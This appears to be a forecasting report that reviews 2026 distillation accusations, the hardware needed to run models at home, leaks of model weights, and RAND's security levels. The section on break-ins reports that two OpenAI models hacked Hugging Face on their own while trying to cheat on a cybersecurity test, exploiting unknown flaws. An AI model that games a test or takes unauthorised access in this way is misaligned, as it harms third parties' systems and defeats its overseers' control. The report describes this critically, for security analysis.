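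His other example was OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer weights than their teachers. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But such voters partly reward style, as they did with Alpaca and Vicuna, and OpenAI has access to its own models' full output probabilities. A smaller model also takes less compute to train only if its developer doesn't train it on proportionally more text.

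Ho and colleagues' capability formula, which puts a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute about eight months behind, offers a rough check. If distillation saves fourfold, the effective disadvantage falls from 10 to 2.5:

lag = 0.168 × ln(2.5) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.28 years, or about 3.4 months

That is close to the recent average lag of open-weight models, so a saving of that size is plausible. But the lag could also be that short because the models' developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute.

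### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had got around this by using resellers. Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives these volumes:

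| Company | Exchanges alleged | Rough number of tokens | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Using tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records. It released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some prompts, DeepSeek told Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is one way to get reasoning that a company has chosen to hide.

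Lambert replied the next day that he thought DeepSeek had collected too little data to have a noticeable effect, but he accepted that the other two had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training. He still doubted that the data was crucial. He may be a little too dismissive of DeepSeek's share, because the models distilled from R1 learned from only about 4 billion tokens, and s1-32B from 1,000 examples. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it had less to gain.

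In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts a single Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, about nine times February's total for all three companies. At the end of September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

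The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim. Their joint advisory of September 2026 named six companies and described distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies said distillation made the companies' model development significantly faster and cheaper, but the advisory's summary gives no figure for either saving. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* also objects that the disclosures as a whole lack such figures.

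*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. Anthropic had also called distillation legitimate when developers use it on their own models. The dispute is about taking answers from a competitor in breach of its terms. Anthropic can observe its own traffic, so its evidence that this happened is fairly strong. It has much less evidence for its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on the extracted capabilities, and it has an interest in people believing that claim because it is a competitor and supports chip export controls.

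### Why the answers are not enough

The technical case against that claim rests mostly on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had R1's forerunner make 16 attempts at each question and scored each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. The model being trained has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the computing, so answers from Claude can't replace them. But if all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same score, and training on them doesn't improve the model. A teacher model's examples can help a lot here by getting the model to succeed some of the time.

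In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics. By contrast, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more important because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way. In *Open models recap*, by Lambert and Brand, Lambert answers that a big training run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that having one of the best closed models grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow.

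The best model is often not the best teacher. Researchers have repeatedly tried to improve the leading open collection of reasoning examples by replacing its old teacher with a stronger one, but they have failed and don't know why. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came too late to have taught Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though earlier Claude models could have. When K3 appeared in July, other researchers complained that nobody had produced evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

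Lambert and Brand add that if copying answers were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM-5.2 or K3 by distilling them, and hardly anyone has. This is a good argument against distillation as a complete explanation, but Moonshot and Z.ai might still have done worse without it. A company with a strong base model and good engineers may gain much more from the same data than a beginner would.

Cutting off Chinese developers' access to the models they distill would show how much distillation helps them, but nobody has managed to do this so far. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) predicts that losing access wouldn't hamper them much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback for some of them. It expects independent companies to suffer most, because firms like Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

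| Who and when | Prediction or claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, March 2023 | Under $600 buys a model that behaves much like text-davinci-003 | It held for short everyday requests, but a controlled test of similar imitators found little gain in ability | Judged it too easy |
| LMSYS, March 2023 | About $300 buys 90% of ChatGPT's quality | The test mostly measured style, and the price left out LLaMA | Judged it too easy |
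| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Others will do the same as Alpaca | Vicuna and others followed within weeks | About right |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Cheap imitation threatens companies like OpenAI | He gave no date or measure of harm | Cannot be scored |
| Gudibande and colleagues, May 2023 | Matching ChatGPT broadly takes a better base model or a vast amount of imitation data | Large new training runs produced the models that matched it | About right |
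| Gudibande and colleagues, May 2023 | Imitating a narrow ability is far more feasible | R1's students and s1-32B did very well at contest mathematics | About right |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Distillation saves several-fold in compute overall, but not tenfold | Nobody has measured the saving in a competitor's model | Cannot be scored |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chinese developers' advances depend in significant part on extracted capabilities | The extraction is well supported, but its effect is unknown | Cannot be scored |
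| *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* and Interconnected, 2026 | Losing access would do Chinese developers limited or temporary harm | They have not lost access | Cannot be scored |

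## Who can run a frontier-level model, and did anyone foresee it?

Distilled models are useful largely because they are small enough to run on computers people already own. The biggest open-weight models are too large for that. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than any home computer can hold. People have been guessing since 2022 how widely models of this class could be run, and most paid too little attention to how fast the size needed for a given ability would shrink.

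### Why memory is the limit

To produce a token, a chip has to read every weight the model uses for that token. This is quick if the weights are in the chip's own fast memory. If they are in the computer's ordinary memory or on a disk, the chip spends most of its time waiting. The memory a model needs is easy to work out:

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
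|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 350 GB | 175 GB | about 88 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3's size) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Nvidia's best gaming cards have 24 GB (the RTX 4090) or 32 GB (the RTX 5090) of memory. A model with 32 billion weights fits on one card at 4 bits per weight but not at 16. A model the size of GPT-3 needs a server with several 80 GB data-centre chips at 16 bits, and more than one of those chips even at 4 bits.

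### How quantization works

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight. To quantize a model, a program splits the weights into small blocks and uses the largest weight in each block to set that block's scale. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to one of a few allowed levels, and stores the levels and the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each level by its block's scale.

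Suppose a block contains the four weights below. With 4 bits, the levels can be the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The weight 0.33 becomes 3.3, which rounds to 3 and converts back to 0.30.

| Original weight | After 8 bits | After 4 bits | After 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.700 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 0.33 | 0.331 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |

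At 2 bits, the one large weight wipes out the other three. Small blocks limit this damage, but each block needs its own scale. With 32 weights per block and an 8-bit scale, 4-bit storage takes 4.25 bits per weight.

Models lose surprisingly little quality at 4-bit precision. In August 2022, GLM-130B's developers reported almost no loss, which let the model, which was better than GPT-3, run on four gaming cards. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reported a 2% to 4% loss in quality from one 4-bit format in tests on recent gaming cards.

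Developers can reduce the loss further by rounding the weights during the later stages of training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI calls the result "lossless", though it is describing its own product. Below 4 bits, the loss becomes hard to ignore. Featherless, which hosts open models, considers a 2-bit version of Kimi K3 the smallest worth using, because 1-bit versions are much worse at programming and using tools.

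### Cottier's estimate and why he withdrew it

In 2022 Ben Cottier examined whether running a GPT-3-like model would be as big an obstacle as building one. He estimated the computing cost of two very large hypothetical uses. A propaganda campaign that wrote as much as 1% of Twitter's users do would cost about $160,000 a year, and a programming assistant for a million software developers would cost about $2 million. The computing to build the model would cost about $13 million.

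Cottier combined the two cases and estimated that the largest viable use would cost about 12% as much as development. He raised this to 20%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%, because two sources said that running models accounted for 80% to 90% of the cost of machine learning. Those figures would mean that running a model costs four to nine times as much as building it, but Cottier gave them little weight because the sources offered no clear evidence and seemed to have an interest in high figures.

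He withdrew the estimate for the most successful commercial models in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. Facebook had reported that 70% of the power capacity for its AI systems went to running trained models, and Google had reported that running models took about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy. Those figures cover many systems besides language models, and energy is only a rough guide to computation. SemiAnalysis provided more direct evidence, estimating that ChatGPT cost more to run each week than it had cost to train.

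Cottier thought his cost estimates for the two imagined cases might still be fairly accurate, but he had wrongly treated them as close to the upper limit. Neither case was a chatbot for the general public, and a company whose service makes money can keep adding servers as customers arrive. He had described that feedback loop in 2022 but left it out of the calculation.

He still thought that anyone trying to limit the spread of dangerous models should focus on their development. A developer has to pay for a whole training run before it has a usable model, whereas a service can start on one server and grow. That seems right for closed models, but focusing on development helps much less once a developer publishes its weights, because others can then run the model without paying to train it.

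Cottier also estimated that about 5,000 people could run BLOOM without help from a hosting company, with a 90% interval of 100 to 45,000. He had lowered the estimate from a higher figure after an employee of an AI company objected. He assumed that a computer-science graduate in the top 1%, with some training in language models, would need three months of full-time work to do it. A reader replied that setting up Galactica, a model with 120 billion weights, had taken about five hours and $10. Cottier accepted that he might have underestimated how easy the software was to use.

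### GPT-4 on a laptop

In December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison ran Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) reports that the model ranked just ahead of Claude 3 Opus and just behind the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on LiveBench, a broad set of tests. Willison had assumed that a model as good as GPT-4 would need a data-centre server with one or more chips costing over $40,000 each. The same laptop could barely run a model in GPT-3's class in March 2023, so none of the improvement came from better hardware.

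Willison's assumption was reasonable for GPT-4 itself. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3, which was released 33 months earlier. At that rate of growth, the leading models of December 2024 would have had nearly 8 trillion weights, but Erdil estimated that they had about a tenth as many as GPT-4. Anyone who assumed that capable models would keep getting bigger would have been far too pessimistic about running them at home.

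Forecasters on Manifold were also doubtful, giving a 31% chance that a model as capable as GPT-4 would run on one RTX 4090 by March 2025. The forecast appears under a related question listed in a January 2025 copy of Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released ...*. Yet Google's Gemma 2, which has 27 billion weights and just fits on that card with its weights stored at 4 bits each, had been available since June 2024. According to Epoch AI, it scored 36% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It was also slightly ahead on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

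Gemma's lead was small on both measures, but Mistral Small 3 did better in January 2025, scoring 46% on the science questions and tying in the users' votes. If those results count as matching GPT-4, the 31% forecast has a Brier score of 0.48, nearly twice the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. A stricter judge could object that a model this small can't hold as much factual knowledge as GPT-4.

Another market, Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?*, concerned how small a model could match GPT-3.5. The question's creator at first thought the answer was slightly over 16 GB. A trader later pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, at 8 bits, would bring the answer below 6 GB. By September 2025, traders gave a 50% chance to a size between 1 and 2 GB. The outcome is hard to establish because, as another trader complained, people publish many quantized versions of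 small models that nobody tests.

### How far behind is a home computer?

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published the most systematic answer. They first calculated the largest model that fits on one gaming card with its weights stored at 4 bits each. The card must also hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far and grows with every token. They allowed about 6.6 GB for the cache at 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software, which left room for about 28 billion weights on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090.

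They then fitted a trend line to the test scores over time of the best open models within those limits, and measured how far it lagged behind the trend line for the best models of any size.

| Measure | Average lag of home-sized models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
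| LM Arena (users' votes) | 12.4 months |

For example, a Qwen3 model with 31 billion weights scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, one point above OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. The three shorter lags are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The data has clear signs of such tuning. MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with under 8 billion weights, scored 60.6% on the science questions, against 60% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 58.6% against 77% on the exam questions. The lag is also longest in the users' votes, which are harder to prepare for than a fixed test, although style can sway voters.

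The assumption of 8,000 tokens is also generous, because reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer. The notes would then take about 15 GB, and by the same arithmetic the RTX 5090 could hold only about 25 billion weights. Several of the best models in the comparison are larger than that. Owners of the card could compress the notes or move some weights into ordinary memory, with some loss of quality or speed.

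A more recent forecast is less optimistic than Epoch AI's trend. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months would put that capability on a home computer between September 2026 and March 2027.

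### What it takes to host Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model divided into 896 "experts". It uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are in use at any moment. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

The 4-bit weights should take up 1.4 terabytes, but Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) lists the published files at 1.56 terabytes. The scales account for about half of the difference, and Moonshot left some weights at 16 bits. Holding the files in GPU memory, without any room for the text, would take 49 RTX 5090s. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, the cards would cost about $120,000. Downloading the files would take about 35 hours on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

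Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips to run Kimi K3, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists set-ups with 16 or 32. Runpod, which rents out servers, ran the model on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and charges $71.92 an hour for them. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two servers with an older chip. Hyperstack, another rental company, had it working the day after release on 32 H100s, which it rents for $64 an hour. The H100 is not on the official list of chips. Both companies have a commercial reason to make hosting look easy, but their prices are real offers.

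Heavier quantization helps only a little. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits on one server with eight H200s, and the 2-bit version that Featherless recommends still takes 861 GB. An owner could instead keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory. At 4 bits, the server has to read about 52 GB of weights for each token, and Featherless assumes this memory delivers 576 GB a second. That allows at most 11 tokens a second, which is tolerable for overnight jobs but too slow for an agent with many steps to complete.

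The cheapest way to host a leading open model has become more expensive. Hosting BLOOM cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $90,000 a year. Hosting Kimi K3 on Runpod's servers costs about seven times as much, or $630,000 a year. Most users have no reason to pay this, because Moonshot sells access for $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. To match that price, someone renting Runpod's server would have to generate more than 1,300 tokens per second, ignoring what Moonshot charges for input. Only a service with many simultaneous users would come close to that rate.

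Anyone can download Kimi K3, but hardly anyone can run it on their own equipment. Renting hardware is much easier. Five hours cost about $360, which a small business or a criminal group could afford, and free software such as vLLM handles most of the technical work. But the company that owns the chips could refuse the customer. Avoiding that risk requires buying a very expensive server or using a smaller model. By Epoch AI's figures, such a model would be six months to a year behind the frontier on tests, and perhaps further behind in practice.

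| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 2022 | The largest use of a GPT-3-like model costs 20% of its development (10–68%) | ChatGPT soon cost far more to run than to train | Judged it too easy |
| Cottier, 2022 | Running BLOOM alone takes a top graduate three months | A reader set up a model of similar size in about five hours | Judged it too hard |
| Cottier, 2022 | About 5,000 people could run BLOOM alone (100–45,000) | Nobody has counted those who could | Cannot be scored |
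| Cottier, 2022 | Someone will make any public model easy to use | Free software and rental companies supported Kimi K3 within about a day | About right |
| Willison, before late 2024 | GPT-4's quality needs a data-centre server | A 64 GB laptop was enough by December 2024 | Judged it too hard |
| Model sizes growing at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (a baseline, not a forecast) | Nearly 8 trillion weights by December 2024 | Leading models had shrunk to about a tenth of GPT-4's size | Judged it too hard |
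| Manifold traders, by January 2025 | 31% chance of GPT-4's capability on one RTX 4090 by March 2025 | Gemma 2 had matched it on two measures in June 2024 | Judged it too hard |
| Manifold traders, September 2025 | 50% chance that the smallest model matching GPT-3.5 takes 1–2 GB | Too few people test small quantized models | Cannot be scored |
| Osman, 2026 | GLM-5.2's capability on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months | Not due until around the end of 2027 | Cannot be scored |

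## How often have model weights leaked, and did the warnings fit?

Moonshot AI chose to publish Kimi K3's weights, but weights can also get out against a developer's wishes. In 2022 there was little sign of that happening. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities left out espionage and leaks by staff because they did not seem to have mattered so far. The specialists he cited knew of no real theft. Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, could not think of a case offhand, but said a victim might have kept it secret. Jeffrey Ladish, another security researcher, knew only of an exercise in which Microsoft's own testers had taken a model.

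Cottier was writing about language models in GPT-3's class, and he was right about those. But the weights of image generators, which are much smaller files, had already begun to leak. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* records that Stability AI's image generator reportedly appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in August 2022. The leak only gave people access a few days early, because Stability AI then published the weights itself.

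The leak at NovelAI that October was more serious. NovelAI was a small company that sold story-writing and image-generation services. An intruder broke into its code repositories, and its source code and the weights of its new anime image generator soon reached 4chan. The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on anime pictures. Hobbyists were using it at home within days, and they later blended its weights into free models of their own.

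### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta said it would approve applications case by case, CyberScoop reported. On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Someone else then proposed adding the link to Meta's page for the LLaMA code.

The four models totaled about 235 GB, which takes roughly five hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quotes a user who had the smallest one running by 4 March, using about 22 GB of graphics memory. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recall the ones people already had. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reports that Meta also said it would keep sharing its research.

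A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that stores LLaMA's weights at 4 bits each and runs the model on an ordinary processor. The smallest model took about 4 GB and ran on a MacBook. Within days someone ran it, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer.

Fine-tuned versions followed just as quickly. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Stanford announced Alpaca on 13 March but withheld the trained weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Withholding them made little difference, because the team had published its data and method. Within days the programmer Eric Wang released a LoRA version that took only hours to train on one gaming graphics card. Vicuna's developers published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, to respect Meta's licence. Vicuna users therefore needed LLaMA as well, which for most people meant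 the leaked copy.

Alpaca and Vicuna came from universities, whose researchers could apply for access to LLaMA without the leak. Most hobbyists could not, and they were the people who tested llama.cpp and made it popular. The program became a standard way to run other developers' models at home, so the tools people built around LLaMA outlasted LLaMA itself. But without the leak, someone would probably have written similar software for the next good free model.

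MosaicML released MPT-30B for anyone to download in June 2023, and Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July. The LLaMA leak therefore gave the public a model of GPT-3's quality at most four months early. That estimate may slightly understate the leak's effect, because excitement over LLaMA could have encouraged both companies to publish.

Meta had also made a leak likely. Sella Nevo, who led a major study of model security at the research organisation RAND, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that Meta gave LLaMA to nearly anyone who asked nicely. Rethink Priorities had estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B on similar terms. If 1,000 people hold a file and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting it, the chance that at least one of them will is:

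1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Ladish called the release a terrible idea and told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", according to Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Fraud of that kind has grown since, but nobody has worked out how much of it came from LLaMA. ChatGPT could already write fluent emails, but OpenAI could block abusers, which nobody could do to someone running LLaMA at home.

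### Miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that people guessed the model came from Mistral AI because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and "Miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantized".

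A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked the model. He described it as an old model that was built on Llama 2 and that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The leaked version was quantized and watermarked. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

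Miqu was still very good for a free model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it beat Mistral's best paid model on some tests and every model except GPT-4 on one. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wrote that fine-tuned versions might outperform GPT-4 "pretty soon". None is known to have done so across a broad range of tasks. In April 2024 Meta published a stronger model of the same size, Llama 3 70B. That July, Meta released the first open model to match GPT-4, which came from a new training run.

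| Leak | How the weights got out | How long until anyone could get something as good with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Someone reportedly posted them before the release date | Days |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | An intruder broke in | Unclear |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Apparently someone with an approved copy posted them | Under four months |
| Miqu, January 2024 | A customer's employee posted them | Under three months |

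### What RAND warned about

RAND (2024) counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leak involving one of the most capable models of its time, citing LLaMA and Miqu. This overstates how capable both models were, since OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after LLaMA leaked, and Mistral already had a better model than Miqu. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that his RAND study was not about leaks like these, because neither company had tried hard to protect its model.

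The study was about determined attackers stealing weights that a company badly wants to keep. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It focused on weights because they combine everything a developer has paid for. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but someone with a copy could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending as much as OpenAI did on training. The thief could also train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer couldn't monitor how it was used.

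RAND then defined five security levels. A company reaches a level when it can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker. The figures below come from RAND's definitions as *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) presents them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for one attempt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers who are not focused on this target | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
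| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by capable states | Up to $10 million | About a year |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the strongest states | Up to $1 billion | Years |

The experts disagreed most about the top of this scale. According to Nevo, some thought standard good practice would stop even the strongest states, while others thought no physically possible defense would. He rejects the first view because standard good practice has failed too often, and thinks the second is overstated because states have sometimes failed to get secrets they wanted.

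The known leaks provide little evidence about who is right. People who already had copies seem to have leaked LLaMA and Miqu, and no state is publicly known to have stolen a language model's weights. RAND's warning was mainly about what companies would need in the future, so the lack of such a case so far doesn't refute it.

Ladish, by then head of the research group Palisade Research, argued in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that securing weights needs no new science. That makes the problem more tractable than many others in AI safety, but solving it could still be expensive. Dean expected companies to need government help to reach level 5.

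### When would someone steal a frontier model?

The best-known forecast of a theft is in AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Its fictional leading American company has only level 2 security in early 2026. By the middle of that year the company has reached level 3, and Chinese intelligence agencies are planning to steal its weights. The agencies may get only one chance, so they have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. The theft succeeds in early 2027.

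Romeo Dean, a co-author, explained the reasoning in *Security Forecast*. About 1,000 employees at a leading American company could work directly with its weights, which made insiders hard to guard against. Dean also expected companies to put off tightening security through 2025, partly because DeepSeek's free models were nearly as capable as theirs. He thought they would tighten it in 2026, once their models could speed up AI research.

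The dates for levels 2 and 3 have passed, but outsiders can't check them properly because companies don't publish their level. In an undated talk, *Security*, one speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections were meant to stop most attackers other than states, but not sophisticated insiders. Both accounts are roughly what Dean expected, though neither covers Chinese plans.

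The date AI 2027 gives for the theft has not arrived yet. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a similar theft, but it borrows AI 2027's companies and models, so it adds little independent support. Dean also polled people at security workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He took this as a sign that current security was far from adequate against states.

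Around May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of ...* gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2027 that hackers had taken a model's weights. An unannounced theft would not count. An automated trader put the chance at 18%, noting that no laboratory had made such an announcement. None appears to have done so since. If none does by the end of 2026, the 41% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.17 and the 18% forecast will have a score of 0.03.

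| Who and when | Prediction or claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 2022 | Leaks and espionage have not mattered so far (a description, not a forecast) | True of GPT-3-like models, but LLaMA leaked within a few months | About right |
| Ladish, March 2023 | LLaMA will bring a flood of personalised spam and phishing | Nobody has measured LLaMA's share | Cannot be scored |
| Labonne, January 2024 | Fine-tuned versions of Miqu might beat GPT-4 soon | A new training run matched GPT-4 six months later | Judged it too easy |
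| Dean, April 2025 | Leading American companies stay at level 2 until 2026, then reach level 3 | Outside estimates roughly agree, but companies don't publish their level | Cannot be scored |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | China steals the leading American model in early 2027 | Not yet due | Cannot be scored |
| Manifold traders, about May 2026 | 41% chance that a major laboratory announces a theft before 2027 | No known announcement by early December | Cannot be scored |

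### Break-ins without stolen weights

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026, though two incidents in 2026 could be mistaken for a theft. One was in April, when people gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, apparently through the contractor Mercor. This account comes from an automated trader on Manifold, which also reported that Anthropic had explicitly said nobody stole the weights. A developer can end unauthorised use by closing the account, but it can't stop someone from running a copy of the weights on their own machines.

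The second incident came in July, when OpenAI reported that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face on their own while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). They exploited at least three previously unknown weaknesses in the two companies' systems. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation by that date that any OpenAI weights were taken. Even if none were, the incident is a reason to take security more seriously, because it suggests that attacks of this quality no longer need a large team of experts.

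### Leaks, releases and secrets

Deliberate releases have spread capability to the public far more than leaks have. According to Cottier, they were already the main way to get the weights of a GPT-3-like model after May 2022. Since then, they have supplied the open models that matched ChatGPT, GPT-4 and later closed models, while the known leaks of language models gave the public access only a few months earlier than it would otherwise have had it. Copies of Llama 3.1 405B reportedly circulated in July 2024, about a day before Meta published it.

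Leaks have probably become rarer because fewer companies share weights privately with outsiders they trust but can't control, as Meta did with LLaMA and Mistral did with Miqu. The leading companies now mostly publish a model's weights for everyone or keep them on servers they control, and neither approach leaves hundreds of private copies for someone to post.

Open releases also reduce what a thief could gain. Open-weight models trail the frontier by three or four months on average, so a stolen frontier model would usually give its new owner only that much of a lead over people using free models. The advantage would be larger for a model like Mythos, which its developer has withheld because of what it can do. Nevo worries most about that case, because someone could still use a dangerous model for harm after its developer had built a better one.

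A thief who wants to stay ahead also needs the developer's methods, which are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to research ideas. Weights are huge files that a company can keep in a few places, whereas an important idea may fit on a page and be known to hundreds of people. The experts consulted for the paper thought even weak attackers could often obtain ideas through people, including employees who talk too freely. Some of the methods that followers seem to rediscover may have reached them this way, but nobody can say how many.

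This record covers only the cases that became public. Spies try to hide a theft, unlike someone who posts weights on 4chan, and the victim may prefer to keep it quiet too. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until 2024. Dean's forecast assumes that the American government would discover a Chinese theft within a month. But Nevo recounts that the intruders in SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign, spent about 14 months inside government and company networks before anyone caught them. A state could therefore have stolen a frontier model's weights at any time in the past year without the public knowing.

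## How far behind are open-weight models now, and why do the measurements disagree?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reached that figure with a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Other measurements from 2026 range from about two months to ten. Testers disagree nearly as much when they measure the same model:

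| Open-weight model | Developer's own comparison | Artificial Analysis index | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months | 2.2 months | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2 months or less, for coding | 3.4 months | about 6 months |

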